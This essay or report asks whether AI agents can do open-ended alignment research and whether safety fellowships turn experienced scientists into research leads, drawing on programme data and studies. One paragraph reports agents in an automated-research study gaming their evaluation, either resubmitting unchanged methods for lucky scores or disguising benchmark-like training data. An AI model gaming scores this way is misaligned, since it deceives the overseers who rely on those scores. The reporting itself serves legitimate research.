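*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the best test of agents on open-ended research, which took place in the summer of 2026. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model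 use per paper and separate credit for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Eleven collaborators had answered a question beforehand about likely failures, and nine of them had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

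Both papers were bad. One author scored the first paper 2 out of 6, and another gave the second a 1. The agents had started with sensible ideas, much like the authors' own, but gave up on them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind could work. Its reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

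Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They kept revising papers they should have abandoned, as an engineer might if she treated every research question as a product to finish. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they required a paper and gave the agents no option to report failure.

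A second run on the table question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, had similar faults. But two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They judged the agents by the standard of a top conference, not against people given the same six days, and a senior engineer new to the subject might well have had her paper rejected too.

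Anthropic has tried to measure judgement on a smaller scale. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of the investigation, rated the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. Following an agent's advice could therefore help a switcher with poor judgement a lot but lead one with good judgement to worse choices, and newcomers often can't tell how good their judgement is.

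### Research with a score

Agents do much better when someone has already defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and flattering agreement, in small language models. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of earlier work, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor and saw the other agents' scores.

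The agents had three to five benchmarks to improve for each fault. On each, their score was the share of the possible improvement that they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark achieved half of the possible improvement. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that greatly improved results on two benchmarks but did not improve them on a third scored zero. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded.

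The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then paid 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they tried roughly 150 methods per fault and kept the best, while the researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas. In a second experiment, agents began from a researcher's idea in 30 runs and chose their own starting point in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, which is more troubling for anyone who hopes to lead by choosing research directions.

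This suggests that 2.5 years in the field added little to an agent's choice of method once the agent had read the literature. Much of insiders' advantage over switchers comes from knowing what people have tried, so that advantage may be shrinking on problems like these. But switchers gain little from this if the team needs neither them nor insiders to propose methods. Also, none of the runs tested an outsider's ideas, and Chen and colleagues note that the researchers in the study weren't necessarily the field's best.

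People had still chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and those choices mattered. When agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't extend to others. The study's monitoring also flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and some tried to disguise training data that imitated a benchmark. The study needed isolated test data, automatic checks of the agents' code and a separate scoring program. Senior engineers know how to build such systems, and research teams will need more of them as they run more agents.

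Implementation work may be easier to automate than it looks. Companies want experienced engineers to balance several aims in a commercial model. In a further trial, a weaker Claude model did work of this kind, creating training data to reduce all ten faults at once in an early version of Opus 4.8, without making any of them much worse. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the audit covered only those ten faults, the early version had already received some alignment training, and most of the study's contributors were working at Anthropic or on its fellows programme.

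### What this means for physicists and neuroscientists

Agents weaken one of the engineers' main advantages over scientists. A neuroscientist who has never used PyTorch can ask an agent to build and run an experiment that would once have required an engineer. A good experimentalist in any field should also notice some of what went wrong in the work of Kirgis and colleagues, including hand-picked examples, samples too small to support a conclusion and a leap from six failures to "impossible".

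But the AI reviewers also noticed the serious faults. They listed them beside many trivial ones, and the agents didn't change course. The scientist is useful if she can pick out the one objection that ruins the paper and persuade the team to start again, which requires knowing the subject reasonably well.

The evidence is mixed on whether physicists can help by contributing unusual methods. Without a novelty requirement, the agents in Chen's study tended to follow whatever dominated the literature, and 98% of their methods for reducing flattery were variations on one approach. When a second model rejected proposals that weren't novel enough, the winning method for reducing power seeking did much better in simulated conversations, but the one for flattery did worse. For both faults, human researchers' ideas scored slightly lower on novelty than the winning methods agents produced without this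 filter. An outsider with a different mathematical background might do better than those researchers, but she would be wise to have agents test twenty of her ideas before she devotes a year to one.

Scientists may be most useful where no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or too rare for anyone to have measured. Someone has to first suspect the failure, then design a task that would reveal it and rule out more ordinary explanations.

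## Whether fellowships turn experienced switchers into research leads

An experienced scientist who wants to find failures that nobody has measured yet needs practice in alignment research and a supervisor who can tell her when a suspicion isn't worth pursuing. A fellowship can provide both, along with contacts, an income and a reference from someone employers in the field know. Fellowships clearly help people get into alignment. It is harder to tell whether they turn people who were already senior into research leads, because organisers mostly count how many alumni stay in the field and how much they publish, not how many end up choosing a team's research questions.

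### What a switcher gets

Programmes differ in how much practice they give at choosing a research question. Anthropic says that mentors in its Fellows Program pitch project ideas, and each fellow picks one and shapes it with the mentor. PIBBSS tells applicants that they don't need a project in mind, because it helps them develop one during the interviews. A fellow who picks from a mentor's list learns which ideas a good researcher considers worth a few months of work, but she doesn't learn whether the mentor would judge her own ideas worth pursuing.

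In 2023, PIBBSS also asked fellows for three written reports over the summer. Each fellow stated a goal and a plan, explained how the work might reduce risks from AI, and imagined why the project might fail. Ammann and Nesic thought this helped fellows produce more and better work. Someone who has run a laboratory may have written dozens of such plans for grant committees, but probably none for a reader who could tell her if another alignment team had already tried the idea.

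A reference from a fellowship mentor may help a senior physicist more than a graduate, because alignment employers probably don't know any of her existing referees. A mentor who has worked with her for three months can vouch for her to those employers. References can also affect who gets a fellowship, since OpenAI (2026) required them from applicants to its new safety fellowship.

Fellows make contacts quickly. One 2023 PIBBSS fellow counted about ten new actual or potential collaborators and about 30 people they now felt able to ask about research. Founders may benefit even more. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the alignment organisation Apollo Research, says in a testimonial for MATS that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the fellowship, because founders need to know and trust each other. Hobbhahn had a doctorate in machine learning, so he wasn't a senior switcher, but a neuroscientist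 would probably have known even fewer potential co-founders.

### Length, pay and entry requirements

The table below gives the latest advertised terms as of October 2026, although applications to several programmes have closed. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* takes place at a research centre in Berkeley. OpenAI's residency prepares people for AI research in general and isn't a safety programme, but it is open to physicists, neuroscientists and self-taught engineers. Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (2025) reports that residents earn a six-figure salary. OpenAI doesn't give the stipend for its safety fellowship in the announcement, but the news aggregator Particle puts it at $3,850 a week in *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*.

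The details of two PIBBSS programmes come from unofficial copies of the Principles of Intelligence home page and its *Affiliate Program* page, so applicants should check those details.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Entry requirements | Target seniority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS fellowship, winter 2026–27 | About 3 months | $3,000 a month, accommodation, workday meals, return flight | Research experience comparable to a doctoral student's; no set credentials | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers |
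| PIBBSS affiliate programme | 6–12 months | $6,000–10,000 a month, more for exceptional people | Not enrolling at present | Established researchers |
| PIBBSS residency with Iliad | 6 weeks | $6,000–15,000, depending on experience | Mathematics, physics, computer science or a related field | Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers |
| MATS | 12 weeks (10 in autumn 2026), then an optional 6–12 months | $1,250 a week, meals, housing or a housing stipend | Vary by track | Mixed |
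| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | Relevant technical or other expertise; no AI safety experience needed | Mixed |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Stipend, with the amount in the job listing | No doctorate, papers or machine learning experience needed | Mixed |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Nearly 5 months | Monthly stipend, reportedly $3,850 a week | References; research ability matters more than credentials | Mixed |
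| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | Six-figure salary | A record of notable technical or creative work | People from other fields, including the self-taught |

A three-month fellowship seems to have replaced the six-week residency. Iliad, which organises the alignment theory conference of the same name, advertised the fellowship for summer 2026 in *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship*. When a reader asked whether a physics degree and some proof-based mathematics were enough preparation, the answer was yes.

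Unusually, PIBBSS designs its programmes for people who already do research. In a funding request, it says its researchers range from mid-doctorate to professor. Most of the other programmes accept experienced people but aren't designed for them. Constellation also has a visiting fellowship and an incubator, but suggests them to people who already have full-time AI safety experience. A physics professor may therefore lack the AI safety experience expected for the senior programmes and be much older than the other participants in the junior ones.

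Pay also affects who can accept a place. A postdoc on $65,000 a year earns $15,000 in 12 weeks, the same as MATS pays, and MATS also provides housing. An engineer on $180,000 would give up about $41,500 in salary over those 12 weeks. Astra would pay her $42,000 over five months, compared with $75,000 in her job. She might also have to resign, because few employers will hold a post open while someone tries out a different career. The senior people who can most easily accept are probably postdocs near the end of a contract, people with savings and academics on sabbatical.

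### How MATS may discount distant experience

Switchers first have to get into a fellowship, and selectors may give less credit for research in another field. *Are the composite weights right?* belongs to a set of web pages about how MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows. An overview of the set gives the date as 10 May 2026. The pages aren't on MATS's website, and their author is unknown. They fit some of MATS's public plans, including its first autumn programme, but that doesn't prove that they came from MATS. It would be safer to confirm the figures with MATS before relying on them.

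According to the analysis, about 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and language models then scored the remaining applicants against written criteria. On the track for empirical research, the scores were combined like this:

composite = 0.50 × *r* × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills.

The multiplier *r* depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the research she has applied to do. Someone with full marks for all three components would get these scores:

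| Experience | *r* | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adjacent | 0.85 | 0.925 |
| Distant | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A physicist with perfect marks but distant experience would therefore tie with an insider who scored 60% for research skills and matched her on everything else. Relevance depended on the projects an applicant chose, so the physicist could presumably have lost fewer points by applying to a mentor who does mathematical work. About 600 applicants went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

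The author checked the scores against mentors' choices. About 67% of the time, a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one mentor ranked had a higher composite score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. The author tried other multipliers for adjacent and distant experience, but these raised the figure by less than one percentage point, so the author called the existing ones "essentially optimal".

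That shows only that the discount matches mentors' preferences. If mentors undervalue physicists, a score that also undervalues them will predict mentors' choices rather well. The check also covered only 480 people who had reached the final stage, most of them by scoring well on the same composite, so it couldn't show whether physicists rejected before that stage would have made good fellows.

One result favours physicists. Mathematics made up 7% of the composite but 23% of the weighting that best predicted mentors' choices, while machine learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. These figures are rough because mentors ranked only 65 of the 480 applicants, and applicants' scores for engineering and mathematics may overlap.

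Data on how fellows perform once they arrive would be more useful, but the author had no ratings yet for the summer 2026 group. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares applications with mentors' later ratings for three earlier groups of 55 to 67 fellows. Application features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the ratings. The author's summary says less than 25%, which contradicts two of those figures and is another reason for caution. A coding test predicted who got in but not how well mentors rated them afterwards.

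Mentors rated fellows separately on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety, but fellows who did well on one tended to do well on all of them. The author suspects a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression influences every score. Employers who want mentors to rate research taste separately from independence and speed might therefore get scores that all measure how much the mentor liked working with the fellow.

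### Three summers at PIBBSS

PIBBSS has published more than most programmes about the results of bringing outsiders into alignment. Its first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About four of the fellows came from physics or the study of complex systems, four from neuroscience or computational cognitive science, and five from philosophy. The others were mostly biologists and economists. PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that the fellowship had a significant effect on 12 who might not otherwise have got involved. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the fellowship was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done.

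The PIBBSS organisers reported that fellows with little research experience found the summer harder and needed more structure, which is modest evidence that experience elsewhere helps. But they suspected that some experienced fellows were still following the incentives of their old fields, and aimed for academic papers when a forum post would have reached alignment researchers sooner. Some also had other commitments that left less time for the project. The organisers also said they hadn't taught enough machine learning for fellows to connect fields such as evolutionary biology with the way companies train current models.

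The 2023 fellowship had 18 fellows with about three more years of research experience on average. The typical fellow was finishing a doctorate or working as a postdoc, so many probably still had less than five years of professional or postdoctoral experience. One mentor told Ammann and Nesic about a fellow who turned the mentor's general excitement about neuroscience and interpretability into several promising project ideas, then chose one of the best and carried it out. At their weekly meetings, the mentor mostly listened to what the fellow had found. Employers hope an experienced outsider will work this way, but a mentor's testimonial doesn't establish that the research question turned out to matter.

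Another mentor gave a 20% chance that Martín Soto, who worked on decision theory, would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment before we all die". Constellation reports that Soto later took part in Astra and now works at the UK's AI Security Institute. The 2023 group also included Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law who proposed a way to make AI companies liable for catastrophic risks. He kept his university post and later joined PIBBSS's board.

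In 2024, the programme moved to a shared office in London for the full three months. The 12 participants included one part-time fellow and a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. PIBBSS reports that they were more senior on average than the previous year's participants and produced work closer to publication. Six of eight mentors rated the outcomes at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to want to mentor again.

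These ratings are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the mentors had helped shape the projects they rated, and nobody rated a comparable group of younger fellows. If the unsigned MATS analysis is genuine, mentors there gave average ratings between 7.2 and 7.5 in four successive programmes, so a 7 may be an ordinary score. A more informative comment came from another mentor, who described one fellow's interpretability work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". That is a good result for a newcomer after three months, but short of what people expect from someone who sets a team's direction.

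Matthew Clarke, who joined the 2024 fellowship from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into parts. He found that these parts weren't independent of one another, although it is convenient to treat them that way. The pattern was heavy-tailed, meaning that a few combinations occurred far more often than most. His training may well have helped, since a biologist who has worked with large datasets would be quick to ask whether supposedly separate things occur together. But he found his question by testing a tool that insiders had already made popular, which is easier than starting a new agenda.

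Yevgeny Liokumovich was already an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto. He worked on singular learning theory, which deals with models in which many different settings of the parameters produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. A central quantity in the theory is the free energy, which balances how well a model fits the data against how complex it is. With *n* examples, it is roughly

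*nL* + λ log *n*,

where *L* is the error at the best parameter settings and λ measures the model's effective complexity near them. Liokumovich derived some of the smaller terms that this approximation leaves out. He specialises in geometric analysis, so he was contributing mathematics that few alignment researchers know.

During Liokumovich's fellowship, PIBBSS wrote that he hoped to have his students and postdocs work on the subject soon. When the fellowship ended, he planned to keep working with interpretability researchers and perhaps supervise doctoral students in AI safety. Clarke was then preparing his results for publication. These PIBBSS reports contain no later account of either man, so it is unclear whether they lead alignment research today.

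Liokumovich's plan suggests that fellowships could produce leads without anyone changing jobs. A professor already chooses questions for a group and has students to work on them. If she can find one good alignment problem in three months, she can go home and lead research on it without an employer having to decide whether she is ready. This would also bring in supervisors, whom the field badly needs. The risk is that nobody in her department will be able to tell her if her second problem is a bad one.

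### A funder's doubts

One funder, who also worked on MATS, gave PIBBSS $25,000. The funder thought that people who create new agendas ideally need 12 to 24 months to develop, and that MATS didn't suit most of them because it was short and chose people to fit its mentors. PIBBSS looked more promising, but the funder feared it was moving away from unusual basic research towards mainstream interpretability. The funder also wasn't sure PIBBSS selected people well, and urged it to publish its methods and ask for feedback.

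Clem von Stengel, who ran the 2024 fellowship, largely agreed, saying that it was important to publish how PIBBSS chooses people and research and that PIBBSS didn't do this very well. Von Stengel added that the feedback shouldn't come only from people in AI safety, since outsiders might be better judges of basic science. Von Stengel was also more optimistic than the funder about basic research, and argued that it benefits greatly from close contact with experiments.

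This last point is a fair defence of some of the shift towards interpretability. But if PIBBSS mainly helps scientists join established lines of work, those scientists will compete with insiders in the areas insiders know best, and a three-month programme gives them little time to catch up. The PIBBSS fellowship is also shorter than the 12 to 24 months the funder estimates is needed.

### What happens to alumni

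Headline figures suggest that many fellows go on to work in AI safety. MATS says that 631 people have taken part since late 2021 and that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Constellation says that more than 80% of Astra's first group now work full-time in AI safety. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company, and over 65% published work from their fellowship.

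For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay independently examined 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, some of which train people for policy or journalism. He estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. He found the profiles through LinkedIn, so he missed people who hadn't listed their fellowship there, and someone who returned to physics after a disappointing summer has little reason to list it. Clay also used AI tools to extract the data, and he decided which jobs counted using his own judgement, without a formal definition. He calls the result directional and not conclusive.

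A gap like this can greatly distort the retention rate. If a dataset covers half of all alumni and 80% of that half have stayed, but only 40% of the other half have, the true rate is 60%. MATS's survey from the third quarter of 2025 may have a similar problem. According to the unsigned overview, the survey was voluntary and skewed towards engaged and successful alumni, and its results should be treated as an upper bound.

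Clay also found that about 11% of the alumni did another fellowship afterwards, including 7% of those from MATS and 20% of those from ERA. He thought this looked inefficient. A reader replied that some people need six months of funding and mentorship instead of three. That seems right for a graduate, but a senior engineer who has already given up a salary may not be able to afford a second fellowship.

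Neither MATS nor Clay gives separate results for people who were already senior. Clay says his data could show how alumni's backgrounds relate to their later careers, but he hasn't done that analysis. His data include only 31 people from PIBBSS, whose first three groups had 50 fellows in total. Retention rates also don't show how many fellows become research leads, because "working in AI safety" includes both people who format data and people who decide what to study. It is also hard to define who has left alignment, since Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams.

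Individual careers are more informative. Jan Betley, the former software developer who helped discover emergent misalignment, took part in Astra and is now one of its empirical research mentors. Adam Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate, and PIBBSS wrote that he would take on fellows at the next MATS programme. His co-founder, Paul Riechers, had been a MATS fellow. At least three mid-career switchers have therefore gone from fellowships or longer residencies to directing or supervising other people's research. But all three are well known because they succeeded, and Shai and Riechers brought an agenda with them, so the fellowships may have helped them a good deal without being what made them leads.

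### More time, and grants without a mentor

Three months is often too short to judge a researcher's independence, so some of the employers MATS interviewed wanted to watch candidates for longer in realistic conditions. Others suggested a four-week trial, which would let organisations assess four or five times as many people, though participants would do less research. A month's trial would suit an engineer who can take unpaid leave but can't resign. It would show how quickly she learns and whether colleagues like working with her, but it is too short to show whether she chooses good questions.

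The longer programmes come closer to turning experienced switchers into research leads. MATS accepts more than 80% of fellows who apply for its extension of 6 to 12 months, according to its website. Someone who does the main programme and a 12-month extension gets nearly 15 months of alignment research, enough to finish several projects and see how they turn out. Principles of Intelligence has also advertised two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute in Toronto, on the mathematics behind AI safety. These give a mathematician or physicist time to develop a research agenda, if she is willing to be a postdoc again.

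PIBBSS's affiliate programme looks best suited to senior people, because it pays more, lasts 6 to 12 months and adapts its support to each researcher. PIBBSS also pairs theorists with experienced machine learning engineers, which addresses one of the problems it found in 2022. One affiliate was Fernando Rosas, a university lecturer with more than 125 published papers on complex systems. He had looked at AI before but saw no way to do the kind of work he wanted until he attended a PIBBSS retreat.

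On a fixed budget, longer support means fewer people. PIBBSS estimated that it cost about $30,000 to add a fellow for three months and $50,000 to add an affiliate for six. With $300,000, a funder could pay for ten fellows for a summer or three affiliates for a year. Funding ten fellows gives more chances of finding somebody exceptional, but affiliates have time to recover from a bad first project. In January 2025, PIBBSS said it would spend extra money on more fellows first. A funder who mainly wants research leads might do better to support several people for three months and then the best two or three for a year. MATS's extension resembles this, although with more than 80% accepted it isn't very selective.

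A transition grant pays someone to change career without placing them in a programme. It suits people who can't move to Berkeley or London, and it lets a switcher choose her own research question. But it doesn't come with a mentor, so she may spend six months on an idea that a colleague could have ruled out in an hour. There is little public evidence about how senior recipients fare.

The best-documented success is an early grant to an organisation. Manifund is a platform that lets selected people give away its donors' money. Its *Regranting in 2026* describes how $143,000 in August 2023 provided the first funding for Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution and obtained a $160 million grant, the largest that Coefficient Giving has made in AI safety. Manifund uses this example to argue for supporting its programme. It openly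 bases its argument on a few big successes, and it doesn't say how many of its small grants produced nothing.

Timaeus is also an odd example of a senior career change. Its executive director, Jesse Hoogland, came through MATS and recommends it for "early-career people". But PIBBSS traces the research agenda to the recruitment of Dan Murfet, an established academic, whom Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel found, as he did Riechers. Gietelink Oldenziel knew the field, saw how each academic's knowledge might help, and went to persuade him. For people with such specific expertise, a well-informed letter may work better than an open call for applications.

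### Records that would show whether fellowships produce leads

To learn whether a fellowship produces research leads, its staff would have to start collecting data before the fellows arrive. For every applicant, they should record the person's previous field, how many years they worked in it after their training, and whether they had supervised people or chosen a group's research questions. After the fellowship, staff should record who chose each project, because carrying out a mentor's idea well shows a different ability from coming up with one.

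The organisers would then need to check what everyone was doing after one, three and five years. They should ask whether former fellows choose research questions for other people, how many people they direct and whether those people's work holds up to scrutiny. They should count research managers separately, since a programme could otherwise report many new leaders without adding anyone who sets a research agenda. They should also keep fellows who left alignment in the count, even if they have to contact them individually.

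Following applicants who almost got in would also help. According to the unsigned overview, MATS made about 120 offers for summer 2026 and put about 63 applicants on a waiting list. Those who never got a place would be a reasonable comparison group, though with slightly weaker applications. Suppose a fifth of both groups were senior switchers. Five programmes of that size would give about 120 senior fellows and 63 senior applicants from the waiting lists. If 30% of the fellows and 15% of the others became research leads within five years, a study would have roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Several fellowships could improve those odds by pooling their records.

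The comparison would be less clear because some people on a waiting list get into another fellowship instead. The study should also include research leads outside AI safety organisations. If Liokumovich now has three doctoral students working on alignment in Toronto, a survey that counts only jobs at safety organisations would miss the kind of research lead PIBBSS hoped to produce.
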